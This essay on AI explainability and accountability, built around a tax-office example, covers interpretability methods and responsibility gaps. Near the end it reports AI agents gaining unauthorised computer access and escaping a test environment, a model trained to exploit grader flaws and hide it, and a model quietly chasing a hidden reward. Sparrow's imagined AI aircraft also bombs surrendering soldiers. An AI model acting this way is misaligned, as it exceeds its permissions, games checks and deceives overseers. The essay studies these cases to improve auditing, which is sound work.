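Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the idea to medicine and also argued against the alternative. Suppose a hospital can't understand program A, so it uses a second program, P, to reveal how A works. P produces an attractive picture, perhaps a heatmap of a scan. But the doctor has no reason to believe the picture unless she has grounds for trusting P, and P may be just as opaque as A.

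This is a good objection to relying on an untested post hoc explanation. But people could establish P's reliability the way Durán and Jongsma propose to establish A's, by checking P's explanations in cases where they already know the answer. Their argument also doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read without a second program.

Accuracy alone does not make a program reliable in this sense. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that two computer scientists built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions, and the network sorted about 95% correctly. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's classification justifies anyone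 in believing that a person is a criminal.

He would instead look for three types of evidence: the program's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and the way a research community comes to accept or reject its results. The face network does well only on the first. This verdict is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. The network seems to have done that, at least for those photographs. Critics can dismiss it confidently because they know that it used nothing but faces, and that a face is no ground for calling someone a criminal. Robbins says an explanation should provide this kind of knowledge, about the considerations behind a decision. Durán grants in a footnote that a post hoc explanation might expose the same flaw.

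A tax office could make a similar mistake. If it trained its network on returns that civil servants had picked in the past, 95% accuracy would mean only that the network's output matched their choices 95% of the time, and the civil servants might have been wrong about who was cheating.

Conditions can also change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that rates how serious a patient's cancer is. It correctly rates doubtful cases from one postal area as serious, because a poisonous factory there raises the risk. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates those cases as serious, so some patients have operations they don't need. Nobody notices, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, there is no way to tell whether it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the error.

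Intelligibility would be an advantage here. A doctor who could see that the algorithm relied on the postal area would know on the day the factory closed that it needed revising. Otherwise, the hospital would have to wait for a new trial, and the delay would harm patients. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem in medicine partly because it can keep people from making sure that a model will work beyond the cases it learned from.

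Durán and Jongsma distinguish what a reliable program justifies a doctor in believing from what the doctor should do. A doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer and still have to decide with the patient whether chemotherapy is worth it. Véliz and colleagues reply that the two questions can be hard to separate. A program's recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on a built-in judgment about how much pain a longer life is worth, which the doctor and patient can't question if they can't see it.

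### What interpretability is for

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes whether machine learning has an important "black box problem". In Krishnan's view, "interpretability" has no clear meaning when applied to algorithms. Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability only as a means to other ends, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and that they might do better to pursue those ends directly.

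The tax office could check for discrimination directly by comparing outcomes. It could count how many honest people the network flags in each district, or run the invented test with pairs of returns. Either could show more than a vague explanation would, but only about biases that somebody thought to test for. And a test showing that the network is fair overall would not explain why it flagged a particular taxpayer. Giving her that explanation is an end in itself if officials owe reasons to the people they affect.

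Babic and colleagues propose replacing explanation with justification. They argue that people need to know whether good reasons support a decision, regardless of what led the system to it. They imagine an algorithm for allocating organs that is simple, fully transparent and fair, except that it cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everyone could understand it.

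Someone could justify a decision by the process behind it or by the pattern of outcomes. Babic and colleagues give the example of a hospital that commits to treating the sickest patients in a flu outbreak, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The commitment could stand if White patients are sicker, but the hospital's justification may fail if it is not recognising illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out which is true, so it still needs an explanation of the pattern, even if it does not need one of the algorithm's inner workings. It could get this explanation by examining a sample of the patients it refused.

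Single decisions raise a harder problem. Suppose a taxpayer has failed to declare some interest from a savings account. An official can truthfully tell her that this justifies an inquiry. But the network may have flagged her because of her postcode, while her cousin across town left out the same amount and faced no inquiry. She has then been treated unequally, even though the inquiry was justified. Babic and colleagues could detect this by examining outcomes across the city, but an official who only had to justify this one inquiry would not discover it.

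### The charge of a double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decisions are opaque too, so demanding more of algorithms is a double standard. In their view, an algorithm need only give the kind of reasons that people ordinarily give one another. Defenders of explicability have already had to answer a similar objection about doctors' hunches.

Two other philosophers, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, accept the double standard and defend it for certain situations, including some in automated transport. People and software differ in ways that give good grounds for treating them differently. People know from experience the mistakes other people tend to make. Drivers can watch for the mistakes of someone tired or drunk, but software may fail on a scene that no human would find difficult. Scale matters too, since a prejudiced clerk affects only the files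 on her desk, while a network applies the same bias to every return in the country. These differences justify stricter checks on software, but they don't show that the checks must be explanations, since more testing might work just as well.

Jocelyn Maclure defends explanations more directly, replying that the comparison between a brain and a network leaves out the institutions in which people make public decisions. Because human judgment is unreliable, those institutions require officials to give reasons, hear objections and submit to appeal. Others can therefore challenge an official's reasons even though her mind may be opaque.

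Babic and colleagues conclude from the practice of American appeals courts that a decision's justification matters and its motive mostly doesn't. An appeals court considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and it doesn't ask what really moved her unless there is evidence of something like a bribe. But this review is possible only because the trial judge had to state her reasons. A network that answers only yes or no gives an appeals court nothing to review, so a human official would have to supply reasons and stand by them.

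Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, take a practical middle position. Their drone is meant to find wounded soldiers and send their vital signs to a medic, who decides whom to treat first. They think the double standard is difficult to escape at present, and that the medic and the machine should both be as transparent as the task requires. The drone's recommendations must be explainable to the medic, and the medic must be able to explain how he used them. This seems sensible, but it leaves open how much transparency a task requires, which is what the two sides disagree about.

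### Interpretable models instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees with these critics that explaining black boxes is a poor remedy. But her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that such decisions should instead use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow.

Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations resembles Robbins's catch. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model. If it always matched the black box, people could use it instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, the person reading it can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Babic and colleagues make a related point about a common method, which explains a refused loan by fitting a straight line to the black box's curved boundary near one applicant. The line may fit well there, but it will go wrong further along the curve,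 so the next applicant gets a different line and a different explanation.

Rudin's proposal avoids this problem because the computer still learns the weights or rules, and people can then read them, as they can with the one-unit tax network. If they notice that the model uses postcodes, they can remove that input before anyone receives a letter.

The main objection is that requiring explanations makes systems less accurate. Robbins treats it as widely accepted that explainability and power conflict. Rudin denies that they must, and reports that three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. *How transparency changed over time* cites a 2018 competition to predict credit risk as another case in which a simple algorithm can do as well as a complicated one. Both problems involve a modest number of facts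 about each person, recorded in a table. Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models where they work, but warn that they are much harder to build for images, text and other data with very many dimensions. An equally good simple model may not exist for such data. Cheon adds that a simple model may rely on a few facts that closely track race or gender, so it can be easy to read and still be unfair.

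How much a loss of accuracy matters also depends on what accuracy measures. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, disputes the common assumption that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability directly implies a conflict between the values behind them. For example, if the tax office measures accuracy as agreement with civil servants who distrusted one district, a readable model that agrees with them slightly less often may be no worse at finding fraud.

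In medicine, London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients die when a less accurate model misses their disease. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that preferring the more accurate black box may itself be a lethal prejudice. A prediction helps a patient only if doctors and patients respond to it well, so a less accurate model that they understand may sometimes do more good. Suppose a black box gives the right advice for 95 patients in 100 and a readable model for 92. If doctors follow the black box's right advice 85% of the time and the readable model's 95% of the time, about 81 patients benefit from the first and 87 from the second. If doctors trusted both models equally, the black box would do better, so the argument depends on how doctors actually behave.

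Rudin has the better case for most of the tax office's work. The office's data are mainly sums, dates and yes-or-no answers, and simple models have done well on such data. Before it buys an opaque model, the office should at least have to build a readable one and measure the difference. If it also wants software to read taxpayers' letters and photographs of their receipts, no readable model may work. The office would then have to choose between leaving that evidence out and relying on tests of an opaque model.

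## Accountability without a person who understands the system

A tax office that relies on tests of an opaque model must still answer to someone for the letters it sends. Several writers think the office can be held accountable through institutions and records even if nobody there understands the model. In their view, this requires an authority that can demand answers and act if they are inadequate, but not an engineer who can explain every flag the model raises.

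### Answerability

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define accountability as an agent's answerability to a forum, which supervises the agent, asks questions and passes judgment. The agent and the forum can each be a person, a group or an organisation. The relation usually starts with delegation. Parliament, for example, gives the tax office power to choose whom to investigate and expects it to account for how it uses that power.

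Answerability has three conditions:

- **Authority recognition.** The forum's side grants the agent authority to act, and the agent accepts that it will have to answer for its actions. Otherwise its reports are only a favour.
- **Interrogation.** The forum can question the agent. People who answer only to their own conscience may be morally responsible, but they are not accountable.
- **Limitation of power.** The forum can monitor the agent and judge its results, so the agent cannot use its power as it pleases.

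A tax office that published a handsome annual report on its network but took no questions would fail on interrogation.

Novelli and colleagues then list seven features that describe any particular case of accountability. They illustrate these with a bank that has to answer to a customer for software that used discriminatory data to judge her creditworthiness. She can ask for an explanation and may get the decision revised. For the tax office, the features might look like this:

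| Feature | Question | At the tax office |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Selecting returns for inquiry |
| Range | About what? | The choice of training data, the tests and the use of the flags |
| Agent | Who? | The office, represented by its head |
| Forum | To whom? | The taxpayer, a tax tribunal and a parliamentary committee |
| Standard | According to what? | Equal treatment of like cases and a maximum rate of wrong flags |
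| Process | How? | A request for reasons, an appeal and an outside audit |
| Implications | What follows? | An apology, compensation, or an order to retrain or withdraw the network |

Nothing in the table requires the head of the office to know how the network combines its inputs or to be at fault for anything.

But intelligibility matters again once the forum starts asking questions. If the taxpayer requests reasons, the office may only be able to tell her that 70% of the network's flags turn out to be right. The tribunal must then decide whether that answer is good enough. The seven features specify who decides and by what procedure, but not what the tribunal should accept.

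Having several forums can also lead to conflicting demands. The committee may want more fraud found, while the tribunal wants fewer honest people bothered. Novelli and colleagues call this the problem of "many eyes" and warn that it can produce a surplus of accountability, with many procedures that do little good.

### Systems that people chose to use

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. He thinks people who say nobody can understand a system focus too much on its machinery. People decided what the system was for, chose its design over others and judged it good enough to use, and others can ask them for their reasons.

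Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system without following its inner workings. One is through its design: who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the finished product meets the requirements. The other is through its behaviour, by measuring its inputs, its outputs and their effects on people. His example is a lending model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes. A proper review should reject the model because nice clothes, though they may well correlate with a good income, do not make anyone creditworthy.

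Kroll calls it malpractice when the owners of a system cannot say why it is adequate. He also rejects the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a system's effects, because the excuse "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but they can still be punished for falling below the standard of their profession.

This is a good answer to a tax office that blames the network. The office can always say why it bought the network and what tests it ran, and admitting that it ran none would be damning. But Kroll has partly changed the question, since a taxpayer cannot learn from the minutes of a procurement meeting why the network flagged her. He accepts that it may be hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, and he does not think a right to individual explanations would solve the problem. His argument shows that owners can always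 answer for the system as a whole, but some of the people it affects want to know more than that.

### Tracing a decision and tracing an understanding

Kroll's approach depends on records. A later chapter, *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020), calls for records that describe what a system really did and stay unaltered until a review, and for outsiders to be able to check both points. Engineers call the resulting property traceability. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which decisions, data and settings produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and which parties were responsible for them. The EU's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging for similar reasons.

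When the network flags a return, the tax office might keep the return exactly as the network received it, the version of the network that was running, the results of the tests before launch and the name of the official who approved the inputs. An auditor could then run that version on the same data and see whether it flagged the return again.

A system can be traceable without meeting the tracing condition, which requires that its behaviour lead back to a person who understands it, and it can meet the condition without being traceable. Suppose the records show that a project manager approved postcodes as an input on 12 May. The trail is complete, but it leads to someone who had no idea what postcodes would do. Or suppose an engineer knew exactly what they would do, accepted responsibility for it and wrote nothing down. The office meets the tracing condition while she works there, but an investigator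 who arrives after she has left may find nothing.

Some technical standards seem to treat traceability as more than a trail of records. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes one definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". The paper objects that recording a reason doesn't show whether it was a good one. A developer might record that postcodes "improve accuracy", which could be true but still a poor reason to use them. Kroll likewise accepts that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or fail to act on them.

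Records therefore help a forum find the right person to question, but somebody still has to decide who that should be. Kruizinga, Zwart and Frissen (2025) observe in *An absurdist ethics of AI* that the principle of explicability calls for "appropriate persons" to be accountable without specifying who they are.

### Many hands

Even a complete record may not show that anyone did much wrong. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket began to fail 37 seconds after launch. Kroll describes how software crashed when it tried to fit a number into a format too small for it. The backup, running the same calculation, had crashed too. The guidance system then received bad data and steered the rocket off course to correct an error that did not exist, and the rocket destroyed itself. Direct losses were about $370 million. The faulty routine was needed only on the ground, but the engineers had left it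 running in case of a short launch delay.

The inquiry could reconstruct all this, yet nobody held any individual directly responsible. Programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have exposed the fault, but they had concentrated on their own parts of the project. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one can attribute it to any one of them. The rocket's software did not use machine learning, so the problem can arise without AI. Novelli and colleagues think that opaque and unpredictable AI systems have similar consequences, since investigators may be unable to tell whether a bad result came from the data, a bug, a programmer's mistake or misuse.

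Kroll regards the Ariane case as only a partial failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency plainly had to answer for the loss and the accident changed how engineers worked. He also thinks organisations can avoid the problem by making leaders explicitly responsible for a whole project, which gives them a motive to look for faults between departments.

Floridi has proposed sharing responsibility among everyone who contributed to an outcome, even if none of them was at fault. At the tax office, the inspectors who chose whom to suspect, the engineer who trained the network and the clerk who sent the letter would all share responsibility for an unfair inquiry, though each did an ordinary job properly. This reflects what happened more accurately than blaming one person, and it gives everyone a reason to help put things right.

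Distributed responsibility also has an obvious weakness. Floridi, Novelli and Taddeo warn in their joint paper that it may leave nobody feeling obliged to prevent harm. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* makes the same criticism of robots that look after people, where a duty shared by the designer, the operator and the institution can end up being neglected by all of them. A shared duty to repair the damage therefore needs a named person who makes sure the repair happens.

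### Whether there is always someone to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that we could not fairly blame anyone for what some machines would do. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. The AI has its own reasons for the bombing, perhaps that prisoners are expensive to guard, and has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers.

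Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and a machine that learns may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, just as an officer who fires artillery accepts that it may miss. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them. The machine itself cannot be guilty in any useful sense, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

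Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act outside their commanders' control but are too immature to bear the blame. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for each death.

The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a reply to Sparrow's argument. People blame commanders for sending children into battle, and an officer who releases a weapon she knows she cannot control may likewise be guilty of recklessness. The argument is strongest if she was not reckless, for instance because years of trials had shown the weapon to be more careful than human pilots. In that case, her decision to use the weapon was reasonable, and it is hard to see whom to blame for the prisoners' deaths.

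The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that this amounts to a gap. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility to some human, there is no gap. If we cannot, nobody is a fitting target and it is a mistake to demand one. Sparrow could accept most of the second possibility. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), Tigard writes that very often nobody really deserves punishment for a technological harm. He and Sparrow mainly disagree about whether that is a loss. The families of the dead soldiers are unlikely to see a weapon that somebody built and launched as a natural accident, like a lightning strike.

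Sebastian Köhler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Tigard's by a different argument. They divide the arguments for responsibility gaps into those about how technology involves people in causing harm and those about what people can know, and they hold that everyday ideas of responsibility can handle both. *Find the Gap* agrees with them on one point, that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of what they do and we hold one another responsible anyway. The paper adds that this practice needs a justification, and defends it on the grounds that expecting people to answer for their actions helps make them more responsible.

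In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) think the dispute depends on what developers can foresee. They imagine a spam filter that blocks an email containing a child's positive HIV test result. The parents never see it, and the child dies without treatment. A neural network starts from random numbers and learns from random batches of data, so its developers cannot sort its future errors into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones. It seems they must be responsible for all of its errors or for none. Søgaard and Stamatiou still deny that AI creates a special responsibility gap, but only because they think human actions present the same dilemma.

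That will hardly satisfy anyone who hoped to keep ordinary blame. The dilemma also seems too stark. A developer cannot know which email the filter will lose, but she can measure how often it loses genuine emails, say one in a thousand, and foresee that some of those will matter. We could blame her for releasing it without measuring this, or without telling users to check their spam folder.

### Gaps worth having

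Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. He has in mind tragic choices, in which every option violates a real obligation. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Whoever makes such a choice may carry guilt for years, and others may blame them unfairly for a decision that had no right answer. A machine could make the choice without suffering for it. But this spares people only if they don't blame whoever delegated the choice.

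One objection is that hospital managers who delegate their hardest decisions to machines remain responsible for what follows. Danaher replies that they can be blameless for delegating, as two parties are when they take a dispute to an arbitrator. Another objection is that companies will use machines to avoid blame for their own decisions. Danaher admits this danger, and wants people to discuss openly beforehand whether a choice is really tragic and whether the machine is reliable.

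Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a welcome responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly a point about words, and Danaher could call the gap something else. A more important problem is that Danaher's argument is narrow. Sending an honest woman a letter because of her postcode is an injustice that the office could have avoided, so it is not tragic in his sense. Where his argument does apply, it gives a reason to spare people blame but hardly a reason to stop questioning institutions, and somebody must still explain in public why a machine should decide.

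### Volunteers and scapegoats

When no one is already responsible for a system, someone could agree to take responsibility for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for autonomous military robots in advance. Tigard also sees good reasons for someone to "take" responsibility when they would otherwise be free of blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes assigning responsibility to the people involved in designing or using a medical system, so that hospitals need not give up systems that outperform doctors.

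But a named person who could neither foresee nor prevent the harm looks like a scapegoat. Suppose the minister appoints a director of responsible AI at the tax office, but gives her no power to switch off the network and no budget for audits. When a newspaper finds that the network has been targeting one district, she resigns and the network keeps running. Sparrow likewise objects that naming an officer ensures somebody answers for the dead, but risks punishing that person for something they did not control. Danaher mentions a related worry from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the human user of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" because that person absorbs the blame for a machine that others designed.

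The director agreed to take the job, so it may be fair for her to lose it, as a minister might resign over a scandal in the department. But her consent cannot make her guilty of discrimination, and it does not help the people in the district.

A better reply is to separate answering from blame. Novelli and colleagues' account allows that she can owe the committee an explanation without being at fault. This removes much of the unfairness if the committee respects the difference, though an angry committee may not. She also needs first-hand knowledge to explain, because if she never saw the test results and had no part in deciding to use postcodes, she can only read out what other people wrote.

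Kroll's argument suggests naming someone else. An article published by AIhub warns that blaming a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions in its training, permissions and deployment. At the tax office, the head approved the network, could have demanded tests and could have stopped it. He may not have foreseen this bias, but he could have paid somebody to look for one, and holding him to account for not doing so is not scapegoating. It may also make the next head more careful. Holding a director to account could not have that effect if the role gave her no power to act on her worries.

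If the head ordered thorough tests, kept good records and acted at once when the bias appeared, and nobody could reasonably have found it sooner, it would be unfair to punish him. He could still explain to the taxpayer what happened, withdraw the network and reopen the other inquiries it had started. Danaher suggests social insurance funds for serious harms that nobody anticipated, and such a fund could compensate the taxpayer without blaming the head.

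## Can anyone understand the AI systems now in use?

Whether the head of the tax office could have found the bias sooner depends on what anyone can find out about such a system. If nobody can understand it, then under Umbrello and van de Poel's strict version of explicability, the office must not use it. The tracing condition may not be met either, since it requires at least one person who understands what the system can do.

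The question is hardest to answer for large language models, the neural networks behind most AI agents, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The companies that build them admit the difficulty. In late 2025, the team at the AI company Anthropic that studies the insides of these models wrote, in an introduction to its research on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), has a section titled "Intellect we don't fully understand".

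### Abilities and mechanism

Both remarks are about mechanism, but a person can know a system's abilities and limits without knowing how it works. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), people can judge this from the system's actions, outputs and any other evidence. The tracing condition requires roughly this kind of knowledge.

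But developers don't always know their models' abilities and limits either. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's internal AI agents worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to the computers of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. It is hard to believe that anyone at either company knew its model would do this.

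A network that takes in a few facts about each taxpayer has a limited range of possible inputs, but a language model accepts any text, so its testers can try only a tiny part of what it will be given. Someone who answers for the model may know how it behaves on tasks like those in the tests but have little idea how it behaves on others. Knowing the mechanism would be valuable if it let that person predict the model's behavior on those other tasks. An explanation can do this only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the output.

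### Scoring the inputs

The most common post hoc explanations score each input by how much it contributed to an output. Two sound methods can give different scores for the same decision, as the one-unit tax network shows. The network adds 2 points for an exemption, 3 for an earlier suspicion and 2 for a large debt, and flags any return that scores more than 4. A taxpayer with all three scores 7 and receives a letter.

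One method removes each fact in turn and checks whether the flag disappears. She scores 5 without the exemption or without the debt, and the network still flags her in both cases. Without the earlier suspicion, she scores 4 and the network no longer flags her. The method therefore attributes the flag entirely to the earlier suspicion.

Another method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It starts with a taxpayer for whom none of the facts is true, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order, and counts how often each fact takes the score past 4.

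| Order in which the facts are added | Score after each | Fact that triggers the flag |
|---|---|---|
| exemption, suspicion, debt | 2, 5, 7 | suspicion |
| exemption, debt, suspicion | 2, 4, 7 | suspicion |
| suspicion, exemption, debt | 3, 5, 7 | exemption |
| suspicion, debt, exemption | 3, 5, 7 | debt |
| debt, exemption, suspicion | 2, 4, 7 | suspicion |
| debt, suspicion, exemption | 2, 5, 7 | suspicion |

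The suspicion triggers the flag in four of the six orders, so it gets 4/6 of the credit, while the exemption and the debt get 1/6 each.

Neither method is wrong about the network. An official who relied on the first would tell the taxpayer that her exemption and her debt played no part, yet with neither she would have scored 3 and received no letter. An official who relied on the second would tell her that the exemption played a small part, though she would still have received the letter without it. The methods measure different things, and a reader can't tell from the scores alone what each one measures.

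Here anyone can check the scores by reading the rule. A large network has no readable rule to check them against, and the methods become less exact. Thirty facts have more than a billion combinations, so software that computes Shapley values usually tries only a sample. Removing facts can also produce returns that no one would file, such as one with a large debt and no income, and the network's output for those may be of little use in explaining its output for real taxpayers.

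Input scores can still expose a crude fault, as they did when students saw that the husky program was relying on snow. The scores are much less useful when a language model has processed a forty-page file. An official may know that the word "interest" on page 12 mattered without knowing how the model interpreted it.

### Looking inside a language model

A language model turns input into output by computing long lists of numbers called activations, one list for each piece of text at each layer. Researchers first hoped to understand a network one unit, or neuron, at a time. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

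Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. A feature might stand for the Russian language or numbers ending in 91. Attribution graphs estimate how much each feature contributed to a given output.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used such tools to trace some of the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. In one case they gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model had written a word of the second line, its internal activity contained candidate rhymes, including "rabbit". This showed that a language model can look beyond the next word, contrary to the simple picture of how such models work. But the finding explained only one small piece of one model's behaviour, and researchers had to interpret the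 graphs by hand.

Teams at two of the leading laboratories have since become less hopeful about extending such work to a whole model. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

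In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly after all. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Jobs that had looked unrelated often developed from a single job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training.

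Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether a neuron's weak responses matter. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, it is also unclear how far the results carry over to the leading laboratories' own models, whose designs are secret. Even a complete list of what each neuron responds to would not explain a decision, just as a list of every civil servant's duties would not explain a policy. Someone would still have to work out how millions of neurons combined to produce that decision. If Cammarata is right, researchers can at least begin that work on the model itself, without first building an imperfect substitute for it.

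### Turning activations into text

The most striking recent progress has come from a less ambitious approach, which translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer, learns to turn an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, learns to turn that text back into an activation without seeing the original. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The idea is that if an activation can be recovered from a text, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

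They measure success by how much better the reconstruction is than always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of guessing the average)

Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. At 0.7, the reconstruction has 30% of the error of the crude guess. The missing part may be important, because a detail such as a postcode might account for very little of the variance and still decide whether the office sends a letter.

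This training does not reward the text for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked it in other ways. They repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the text at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the text, changed related words to match, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half the attempts, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the text reflected something the model was using, though the other attempts failed and some successes read oddly.

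A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not contain the answer. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translated text and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

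Researchers also used the method to find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations kept referring to the user's supposed native language, often before there was any plausible clue to it. That led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

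But the translations also contain falsehoods. For the rabbit couplet, one quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring pieces of text. They could establish this only for claims about what the model had read, because nobody can check a claim about what the model was "thinking" by comparing it with the text.

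### Does the text describe the model?

A fluent translation might come from the translator's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with two earlier methods, Patchscopes and one from *LatentQA*. The *LatentQA* method trains a language model to answer open questions about another model's activations. A typical task was to name a country's currency from the activations that the country's name had produced. They compared each method with a model that read the original text but saw no activations.

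The model that only read the text did as well or better. With Llama 3, it scored 64% on average, against 64% for LatentQA and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the translator knowledge that the model under study lacked. The translator often answered from its own knowledge, and so wrongly attributed that knowledge to the model under study.

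Li and colleagues did not test the newer method, and their first result applies only partly to it. Reading the prompt would not have been enough to switch a rhyme or turn even numbers into odd ones. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full text would probably do well on the five tests they used to track the method's progress.

The source of the knowledge matters most in their auditing experiment. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then tried to discover this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In these trials, the agents had no access to the data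 that had implanted the motive.

The verbalizer, however, began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the flaws. When its text mentioned them, it might have been drawing on that training rather than reading the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, since the copy learned it too, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

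*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team no longer concentrates on fully understanding models' mechanisms and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is the worry that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so that people who read only what a model writes will miss problems. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* a better version of one such tool, a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, though they asked readers to treat the result like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

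### What a model writes before it answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is much easier to obtain than a translation of activations, and a tax official could read it without any training. If an AI agent wrote that a return omitted the interest on a savings account, the official would seem to have the explanation the taxpayer is owed.

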